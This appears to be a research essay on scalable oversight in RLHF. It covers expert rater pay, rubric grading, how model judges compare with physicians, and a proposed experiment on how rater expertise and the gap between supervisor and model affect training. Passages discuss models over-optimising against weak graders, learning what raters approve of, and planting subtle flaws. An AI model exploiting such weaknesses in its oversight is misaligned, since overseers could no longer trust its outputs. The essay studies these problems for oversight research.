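| Average on Mercor | $111 |
| Doctors | $110–250 |
| Finance specialists | $60–180 |
| Lawyers | $60–150 |

Some offers are higher. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys.

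Mercor's average rate is about 3.6 times that of an ordinary AI trainer, which allows a rough estimate of when an expert is worth the higher price. This estimate assumes that experts and amateurs take equally long over each comparison and that all their errors are random. By the earlier formula for the number of labels needed, an expert would have to be right about 78% of the time to be better value than an amateur who is right 65% of the time. If the amateur is right more than about 76% of the time, even an expert who is always right would be worse value.

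Developers who pay these rates for ordinary comparisons must therefore think that amateurs are close to guessing or make systematic errors. But experts also do much work besides comparing answers. Dagens PS describes doctors, lawyers and mathematicians writing cases and problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correcting its answers, which amateurs could not do.

High pay also partly reflects what professionals can earn elsewhere. One doctor in the Dagens PS article said his hourly rate matched his medical salary. A developer has to offer about that much to hire him, regardless of how much his feedback improves the model.

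Mercor has a commercial interest in the belief that expertise is scarce and valuable. Its chief executive made the claim that developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply. Even the $31 average for ordinary trainers is a figure Mercor compiled from job sites. A comparison of models trained on expert and amateur feedback, with everything else the same, would settle how much expertise matters, but developers rarely publish one.

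The number of professionals hired may also overstate how much professional knowledge reaches the models. 凤凰网's feature describes a former journalist and marketing writer, identified by the pseudonym Katya. Her first Mercor project involved writing questions, ideal answers and detailed marking criteria, but the client cancelled it within days. Her next assignment was to grade chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of these conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English.

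### How one expert can grade thousands of answers

Katya's marking criteria were a rubric. For the question about whether two medicines are safe together, a pharmacist might award 8 points for explaining the risk to someone with poor kidney function and 3 for suggesting a talk with a pharmacist, and deduct 10 for recommending too high a dose. A model then checks each answer against the list and adds up the points, so the pharmacist doesn't have to read the answers.

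If the rubric takes the pharmacist three hours at $111 an hour and training produces 1,000 answers to the question, the pharmacist's time costs $333, or about 33 cents per answer. Having the pharmacist read each answer for ten minutes would cost about $18,500.

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI published in 2025, works in this way. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points (*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, 2026). Other researchers can reuse the rubrics because they are separate from any particular model's answers. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied them to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 made all 41,180 decisions about whether a summary met a criterion, which would have taken a physician nearly 700 hours at one minute each.

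HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, but developers also use rubrics in training. Gold describes how Mercor's experts consult others in their field to write a rubric, then grade a model's responses by it, and the grades are used to train the model. Consulting others may remove one expert's eccentricities before they affect thousands of scores, but it can't remove a mistake that the whole profession makes, which the rubric would apply to every answer.

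### What the rubric's author did not foresee

Judging an answer is easier than producing one, but someone writing a rubric loses part of that advantage. They must say what a good answer contains before seeing one, which is close to writing the answer themselves.

Alice Chiao, a physician who trains models through Mercor, told Gold that a model sometimes gives answers she wouldn't have thought of. If she reads such an answer, she can recognise that it is good and reward it, but a rubric she had already written might give it no points. The further a model gets ahead of the rubric's author, the more often this will happen, and training will favour the answers the author had in mind over better ones. I therefore expect the tolerable gap between expert and model to be smaller with a fixed rubric than when the same expert reads the answers, although a developer could afford far fewer expert readings.

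Unforeseen mistakes cause the opposite problem. A model could satisfy every item on the pharmacist's list and add an invented statistic without losing points. About 30% of the criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content to avoid, but people writing criteria can only list the errors they expect. They can add a general criterion, such as "makes no false medical claims", but the grader then has to recognise false claims by itself, so the feedback on that criterion is limited by the grader's own expertise.

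Experts can revise a rubric as the model changes, much as Ye and Benton's grader needed critiques of the model's latest stories. Chiao does something similar when she writes a safer version of an answer that could mislead or alarm a patient.

As a model improves, though, its remaining weaknesses get harder to find. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for Surge AI, another supplier of training data. Dagens PS reports that he writes problems he is sure no model will be able to solve for another two years, gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour.

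### When models do the grading

Developers also use models to compare answers. Coyne describes this as a major new trend and cites early studies in which training on a model's rankings worked as well as training on people's, or better, at much lower cost. In a version called constitutional AI, people write general principles of good behaviour and a model decides which answer follows them better.

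The results Coyne cites come from benchmarks, which may not measure whether a grader can supervise a model in a subject that neither understands. In Ye and Benton's experiments, training a model with a grader no more capable than itself soon led to over-optimisation.

Tests on medical answers suggest that the more limited job of applying a rubric is easier to automate, but model graders still often disagree with physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on 3,000 pairs of answers and criteria from HealthBench. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Perfect agreement scores 1, and flipping a coin scores 0.5 at best. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, almost exactly the 0.709 that HealthBench's creators had reported.

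That check covered only the 34 criteria that HealthBench shares across many conversations. About 85% of the criteria in the study of Google's summaries were written for a single conversation, so the 0.707 doesn't show how accurately GPT-4.1 applied them. GPT-4.1 may have done better on specific criteria, such as whether a summary mentions a named drug, or worse on criteria that require more medical knowledge.

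*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, reports higher figures for its own model judge. The judge scored 0.844 against one group of physicians and 0.808 against another, with 82,500 decisions per group. The two tests use different criteria, so the difference doesn't show that the Chinese judge is better.

Both tests still use physicians as the standard for checking the grader. That works as long as physicians are more reliable than the grader, but they also disagree with each other about HealthBench's criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* notes that 94% of its cases have only two physician graders, so when they disagree, there is no majority for a model to match.

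The share of feedback that comes from people therefore depends on what one counts. In rubric-based grading, people may write every criterion while a model does all the scoring, so a developer could describe the same system as almost entirely human or almost entirely automated.

Some of the feedback that developers buy as human comes from AI models. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, which its time-tracking software is partly meant to prevent. If a contractor submits the verdict of a chatbot similar to the model being trained, the developer pays an expert's rate for feedback from a system no more capable than that model.

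## An experiment that varies expertise and the supervisor gap together

None of the studies described so far trained several models of different ability on feedback from both experts and amateurs. Ye and Benton changed the grader, Burns and colleagues changed the gap between supervisor and model without using human raters, and sandwiching experiments usually have one group of people and one model. An experiment that varied both the raters and the model would show how quickly training gets worse as the gap widens, and whether expertise slows this. It would need no new techniques but would be expensive, and trustworthy gold judgements are hard to obtain for the strongest models.

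### Building the 24 cells

The design starts with raters at three levels of expertise. For the question about two medicines, these could be members of the public, second-year pharmacy students and practising pharmacists. With only the first and last groups, researchers couldn't tell whether the benefit of expertise grows steadily or appears at some threshold, as Irving and Askell suspected it might in debate.

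Raters in each grade rate answers from four models of increasing ability, which makes 12 combinations. The weakest model should be about as good at the task as the amateurs, and the strongest should be better than the pharmacists. To put people and models on one scale, the researchers give them all the same test and convert each score to log-odds, ln(share right / share wrong). A score of 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 2.2, so a model that scores 90% is 2.2 units ahead of a rater who scores 50%.

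The researchers then run every combination once with assistance and once without, making 24 cells. The assistance should be search results and a critique of each answer, but no verdict, because people tend to defer to verdicts. A copy of the model in that cell should write the critiques, since a developer training its best model has no better model to use. The researchers should also record how well the critic judges the same pairs alone, to see whether the assisted raters do any better.

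The procedure is the same in every cell:

1. The model writes two answers to each of a fixed set of prompts.
2. The cell's raters choose between them.
3. A reward model, of the same size in every cell, trains on those choices.
4. The main model trains on the reward model's scores, and the researchers save a copy at regular intervals.
5. Gold judges compare the saved copies' answers to new prompts with the answers the model gave before training. They don't know which cell an answer came from.

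The gold judges need to work without seeing any AI verdicts. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, the experts used AI feedback to settle their final scores. The researchers therefore also built a separate standard from the ratings the experts gave before seeing that feedback, leaving out the highest and lowest.

Each model also needs a run that uses the gold judgement as its feedback. If even that run brings little improvement, the model has almost nothing left to gain on the task, and a poor result with amateurs is weak evidence about the quality of their feedback.

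All cells should use the same number of labels. It would also be useful to repeat the amateurs' cells with four times as many labels. The extra labels should help a lot if the amateurs' errors are mostly random, and very little if they are systematic.

The gap is the model's ability minus the rater's, so within a single subject, a wider gap for the same raters always means a more capable model. If training failed, the results couldn't show whether the cause was the gap or something else about capable models. Using two subjects helps to separate these explanations. If pharmacists and tax advisers both rate medical answers and tax answers, the same model may be far ahead of the pharmacists on tax but only slightly ahead of them on medicine. Each group is also expert in one subject and amateur in the other, so differences between the groups in pay, diligence and general education largely cancel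 out.

### Why each cell needs a trained model

A much cheaper version would stop after the raters had chosen and check their choices against the gold judgement. This would measure feedback quality at each gap, but only on answers the model writes before training, so it would miss over-optimisation. Ye and Benton showed with their story graders that equal accuracy on those answers doesn't guarantee equal results from training.

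Raters' accuracy can fall during training even if the reward is perfect. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes an experiment from his time at OpenAI that used school mathematics problems with known answers. When researchers trained a model only to get the answers right, people became worse at judging its solutions. When they also trained it to convince a small model that checked its work, people became more accurate and faster. The problems were so easy that the researchers had to limit people to 45 seconds per problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over to careful raters. Still, the result means that raters' accuracy depends partly on how the model learned to write.

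Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model scores good and bad answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the likely answers of the model being trained. If those answers all get nearly the same score, training has little signal to learn from. The paper proves that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to variance^(−1/3), so a variance eight times smaller doubles this minimum. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can therefore train a model much more slowly than an inaccurate one that spreads its scores out.

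Razin and colleagues also showed that the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's answers but nearly identical scores to another's. Some of their proofs use a simplified kind of model, but experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters supported the results. The most capable model in the design may have this problem, because its answers may all look good to amateurs. Training could then be slow even if the amateurs' rankings were mostly right. If the researchers stopped every cell after the same number of steps, they might mistake slow training for an intolerable gap.

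To guard against that mistake, the researchers can use the saved copies to plot the gold score against how far each copy has moved from the starting model, then compare whole curves across cells. The gold judges should also note problems that a single score can miss. Lambert points out that too much RLHF can make a model wordy, flattering or rigid even when no measurement shows that it is exploiting the reward.

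Raters will also need to label new answers as the model changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of feedback, using a gold-standard reward model as the truth. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds, and restarting from the original model each time was most reliable. Three rounds therefore seem sensible. But amateurs with a fixed misconception would repeat it in every round. If expertise works mainly by removing systematic error, the experts' lead should therefore grow with each round.

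Researchers who can't afford 24 full training programmes can instead have each model write 64 answers to a prompt, let the cell's reward model pick the best, and have the gold judges assess that answer. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found over-optimisation in this kind of selection as well as in reinforcement learning. Researchers could use this method in all 24 cells, then fully train the models only in the cells near the point where feedback seems to stop helping.

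### Ways to make raters more or less expert

The choice of method affects which kind of error the weaker raters make, and so which result the experiment is likely to find.

| Method | Likely errors by the weaker raters | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Systematic where laypeople share a misconception, random elsewhere | The groups differ in more than knowledge |
| Tested skill | A mixture, which the test itself can help to separate | A short test puts people in the wrong group |
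| Time limits | Mostly random, until the model learns what hurried readers skip | Raters keep their knowledge |
| Withheld information | Systematic if raters rely on tone instead, random if they guess | Raters may know that something is missing |
| Group discussion | Less random error, but members may adopt one person's mistake | Verdicts are no longer independent |

Credentials are the closest match to what developers buy, but they can indicate very little expertise. The "expert raters" in *EduPanel* needed only an undergraduate degree and some teaching experience. People with and without credentials may also differ in effort, and researchers can reduce that difference by paying for accuracy. Wen and colleagues, for example, paid their readers $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

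Testing the raters means the experimenter doesn't have to rely on their job titles. Two of the ten supposed non-experts in Bowman and colleagues' experiment outscored the model, which only a test could have shown. The test needs enough questions to be precise. A rater who gets 70% right on average will usually score between 52% and 88% on 25 questions, and between 61% and 79% on 100. Weak raters who spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options are probably guessing, while those who keep choosing the same wrong option share a misconception.

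With time limits, such as the five minutes per question in Bowman and colleagues' reading task, researchers can randomly assign the same people to good or bad conditions. However, time limits simulate a lack of expertise poorly, because a rushed pharmacist still knows which drugs are dangerous and will probably notice a familiar problem at a glance.

Withholding information comes closer. For instance, half of the pharmacists could judge answers without seeing the patient's kidney results, and the researchers could increase the handicap by hiding more of the record. Other pharmacists could supply the gold judgement using the full record, which the main model must also have. This method can produce strong systematic error, as it did in the reward models that Chandna and colleagues examined. The imitation is still imperfect, because a pharmacist who can't see the kidney results knows that they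 matter, while an amateur may not.

Discussion among raters is better treated as a form of assistance than as a way of creating experts. It can help or do nothing, depending on whose answer the group adopts. Suppose each of three amateurs knows the better answer to 20% of comparisons and guesses on the rest, so each is right 60% of the time. A majority vote without discussion is right about 65% of the time. If anyone who knows the answer always persuades the others, the group is right 74% of the time. If the most talkative member always decides, the group is right 60% of the time, the same as one amateur alone.

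It is probably best to base the three grades on tested skill and to have pharmacists and tax advisers exchange subjects. A smaller experiment that withholds information from randomly chosen raters would also be useful, because random assignment gives much better evidence that knowledge itself caused the difference.

### From the results to a tolerable gap

The analysis needs one measure of success for all cells, here called accuracy. In the full experiment, accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the gold judges prefer the model's answer after training to its answer before. In the cheap version, it is the share in which the rater chooses the answer the gold judges prefer. Chance alone would give 50% in both.

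Suppose that the unassisted cells fit the following equation, whose numbers are invented for illustration:

logit(accuracy) = 0.5 + E − 0.5g

Here logit means the log-odds, *g* is the supervisor gap, and *E* is 0 for amateurs and 1 for experts. Suppose also that the developer's standard is an accuracy of 60%, which has a logit of 0.405. Solving for the gap at which each group just meets this standard gives:

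amateurs: 0.5 − 0.5g = 0.405, so g = 0.19

experts: 1.5 − 0.5g = 0.405, so g = 2.19

On the ability scale, 0.19 is the distance between test scores of 50% and 55%, and 2.19 is the distance between 50% and 90%. In this example, amateurs could usefully train only models slightly more able than themselves, while experts could train models far more able than themselves. If experts were also one unit more able than amateurs, the most capable model the experts could usefully train would be 3.19 units above the amateurs.

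With a standard of 70%, the tolerable gap is −0.69 for amateurs, who would have to be better than the model, and 1.31 for experts. The difference is still 2, because it equals the benefit of expertise (1) divided by the harm from each unit of gap (0.5). Assistance can enter the equation in the same way as expertise. If it added 0.4 for amateurs, their tolerable gap at the 60% standard would rise from 0.19 to 0.99.

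#### If the value of expertise changes with the gap

The equation assumes that expertise is equally valuable at every gap. It might not be. Experts could lose their advantage as the model moves beyond anything they have studied, or amateurs could become helpless while experts still notice the worst errors. An interaction term, *kEg*, allows for both:

logit(accuracy) = 0.5 + E − 0.5g + kEg

The table shows how accuracy falls with the gap, and the tolerable gap at the 60% standard.

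| Raters | g = 0 | g = 1 | g = 2 | g = 3 | Tolerable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% | 0.19 |
| Experts, *k* = −0.25 | 82% | 68% | 50% | 32% | 1.46 |
| Experts, *k* = 0 | 82% | 73% | 62% | 50% | 2.19 |
| Experts, *k* = 0.25 | 82% | 78% | 73% | 68% | 4.38 |

All three groups of experts are equally good when the model is at their own level. A study that compared experts and amateurs only at that level wouldn't reveal any difference between the three groups, even though one tolerates a gap three times as large as another. This is the main reason to vary expertise and the gap in one experiment. If *k* reached 0.5, the experts' accuracy would not fall as the gap grew, much as stronger debaters made no difference to the judges in Engels and colleagues' debates.

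The equation also predicts that the amateurs will fall below 50% once the gap exceeds 1, which would happen only if they made systematic errors. The researchers should therefore also fit a curve that levels off at 50% and see which matches the results better.

The estimated limit can be quite uncertain even if every accuracy is known fairly well. If each unit of gap lowered the logit by 0.3 instead of 0.5, the experts' tolerable gap would be 3.65, and if each unit lowered it by 0.7, the tolerable gap would be 1.56. Estimates beyond the tested range are even less reliable. If the widest gap in the experiment is 3, the researchers should report an estimate of 4.38 only as "more than 3".

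### How many judgements the experiment needs

Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that the true accuracy is 70% in one cell and 75% in another. The researchers want an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the usual 5% level. The number of judgements needed in each cell is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

This assumes that the judgements are independent, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other because some people are stricter or more careful than others. If each person gives *m* judgements with a correlation of *ρ*, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With 50 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 3.45, so each cell needs about 4,300 judgements from about 86 people. Asking each person for more judgements wouldn't help much, because at this correlation a cell needs at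 least 63 people however many judgements each person gives.

With 4,300 judgements in each of 24 cells, the experiment needs about 103,000 judgements. If gold judges take five minutes over each comparison and earn Mercor's average of $111 an hour, the judgements would cost about $950,000. The researchers can reduce this by spreading each judge's 50 comparisons over all the cells, about two in each. The factor then falls to about 1.05 and the cost to about $290,000. A strict judge also affects every cell roughly equally. The researchers can't do the same with the raters who supply the feedback, since nobody can be both an amateur and an expert in the same subject.

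Recchia and colleagues calculated that 192 participants would give them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) when comparing people with a model whose accuracy was already known. Comparing two cells takes more data because the accuracy of both is uncertain.

About 105 independent judgements per cell would be enough to detect a 5-point average effect of assistance, because that estimate compares 12 cells with 12 others. But the experiment is mainly meant to find out whether the experts' advantage is larger at one gap than at another. Detecting a 5-point difference in that advantage takes about 2,500 judgements per cell, because it requires comparing two differences.

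Collecting more judgements also can't show whether a cell's result came from a lucky training run, and Ye and Benton's results suggest that this is a risk. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two cells would take about six runs of each, or 144 runs in all. Each run of a cell should use labels from different raters of the same grade, so that the variation between runs includes the effect of which raters were recruited.

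### When no expert is ahead of the model

The cells with the widest gaps are the hardest to score. To measure how far a model is ahead of pharmacists, the researchers need a gold judgement more accurate than either's. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its newest model, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. Specialists scored 65% on the full GPQA. The two question sets differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but few scientists could reliably correct such a model on questions like these. If an expert is right 80% of the time, a model is right 96% of the time, and their errors on two-way choices are independent, the model is right in 86% of their disagreements.

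The shortage is uneven. In the same table, Astra scores 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Test writers can take their time and get help with such questions, so an answer key can be better than any one rater. Keys contain mistakes too, and Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in MMLU when they first tried its questions on people. For the main experiment, hard questions with a carefully checked key are probably the best choice, as long as neither the raters nor the reward models have access to the key.

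#### Older models

Researchers could also use models that specialists can still beat, such as GPT-4. This is cheap and makes gold judgements easy to get, but it can measure the amateurs' tolerable gap only up to the specialists' level, and it can't measure the specialists' tolerable gap at all. Newer models may also be harder to supervise for reasons that a difference in test scores doesn't capture, such as being better able to predict what raters will approve of. Researchers could check this by fitting the equation to the results for the three weaker models and testing whether it predicts the results for the strongest.

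#### Planted errors

Leike suggests taking an answer of unknown quality and adding a flaw to it. The altered answer is almost certainly worse than the original, so researchers know which of the two a good rater should choose, however capable the model is. He warns that planted flaws are quite difficult to make natural.

In Leike's example, OpenAI trained a model to find bugs that people had inserted into programs, and it became much better at finding bugs of that kind. When people used it to judge whether real programs worked, their accuracy rose on average, but not by a statistically significant amount. Leike also proposes training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and serious as possible, which would be closer to the errors that training against a rater might produce.

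Planted errors can also fail to test the expertise that the experiment is meant to study. *EduPanel* replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones to see whether its experts would notice, but it excluded cases in which spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video. This makes sense for measuring attention, but it removes the cases in which expertise matters most. This experiment should include both errors that any careful reader can find, such as a miscopied dose, and errors that take expertise to recognize, such as a correctly copied dose that is dangerous for the patient.

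#### Specialists who can each rule something out

Even when no expert knows the right answer, some may know that a particular answer is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments to evaluate models and to improve systems built from them.

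In the simplest case, every question has four options and specialists are equally likely to rule out each of the three wrong ones. A model that is wrong 9% of the time will then give the ruled-out answer 3% of the time. The researchers can reverse this calculation to estimate the model's accuracy as 91% without knowing any of the right answers. They need about three times as many labels as they would with an ordinary answer key, and the estimate is too high if specialists mostly rule out options that no good model would choose. This method is practical for scoring multiple-choice questions but harder to apply to two long pieces of advice.

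#### Proofs and outcomes

Proof-checking software can confirm that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the last, even when the proof's author is far more capable than the reader. OpenAI reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Raters could choose between ordinary written versions of proofs at this level, while the researchers checked hidden formal versions to see which were valid. This check provides the most reliable gold judgement for very wide gaps, but it doesn't measure whether a proof is clear or interesting, and raters' errors in mathematics may differ from their errors about medicines or prose.

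Events can also settle a question, as in Cotra's stock-picking proposal. If a model forecasts events that happen after its training, there is no answer for anyone to leak. However, forecasts take time to resolve, and the results are noisy because a well-reasoned forecast can turn out wrong. Distinguishing a model whose yes-or-no forecasts are right 60% of the time from one whose forecasts are right 55% of the time takes about 1,530 independent forecasts from each. Waiting for the outcome is also unacceptable in some cases. Leike's example is waiting to see whether an AI agent's actions harmed someone.

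#### Authors with unpublished answers

In open-ended work, an expert can have an advantage over the model because they have already spent months on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

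They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they abandoned promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions that their evidence didn't support. The authors could see this partly because they had considered similar ideas. The authors' results weren't public, so the agents couldn't have found them online.

The method has drawbacks. The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. They published the reviews and most of the other materials so others can check their judgement.

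The study suggests three grades of rater for this experiment: specialists in the authors' narrow field, other machine learning researchers, and people outside the field. They could rate the papers without having seen the authors' results, and the authors could supply the gold judgement. Ordinary reviewers would be a poor gold standard. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues write that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun.

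The set would need good papers as well as bad ones. When AI reviewers assessed two bad papers, they found many of the same faults as the authors did, but gave serious and minor faults similar weight. Because both papers were bad, the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI's usual verdict of "weak reject" showed good judgement or a habit of rejecting everything.

This method takes too much reviewer time to use for most of the 24 cells. If each review takes two days, 1,250 reviews would take one person about 11 years. A few dozen reviews would be feasible and could show whether raters who do well on questions with an answer key also do well on research without one.
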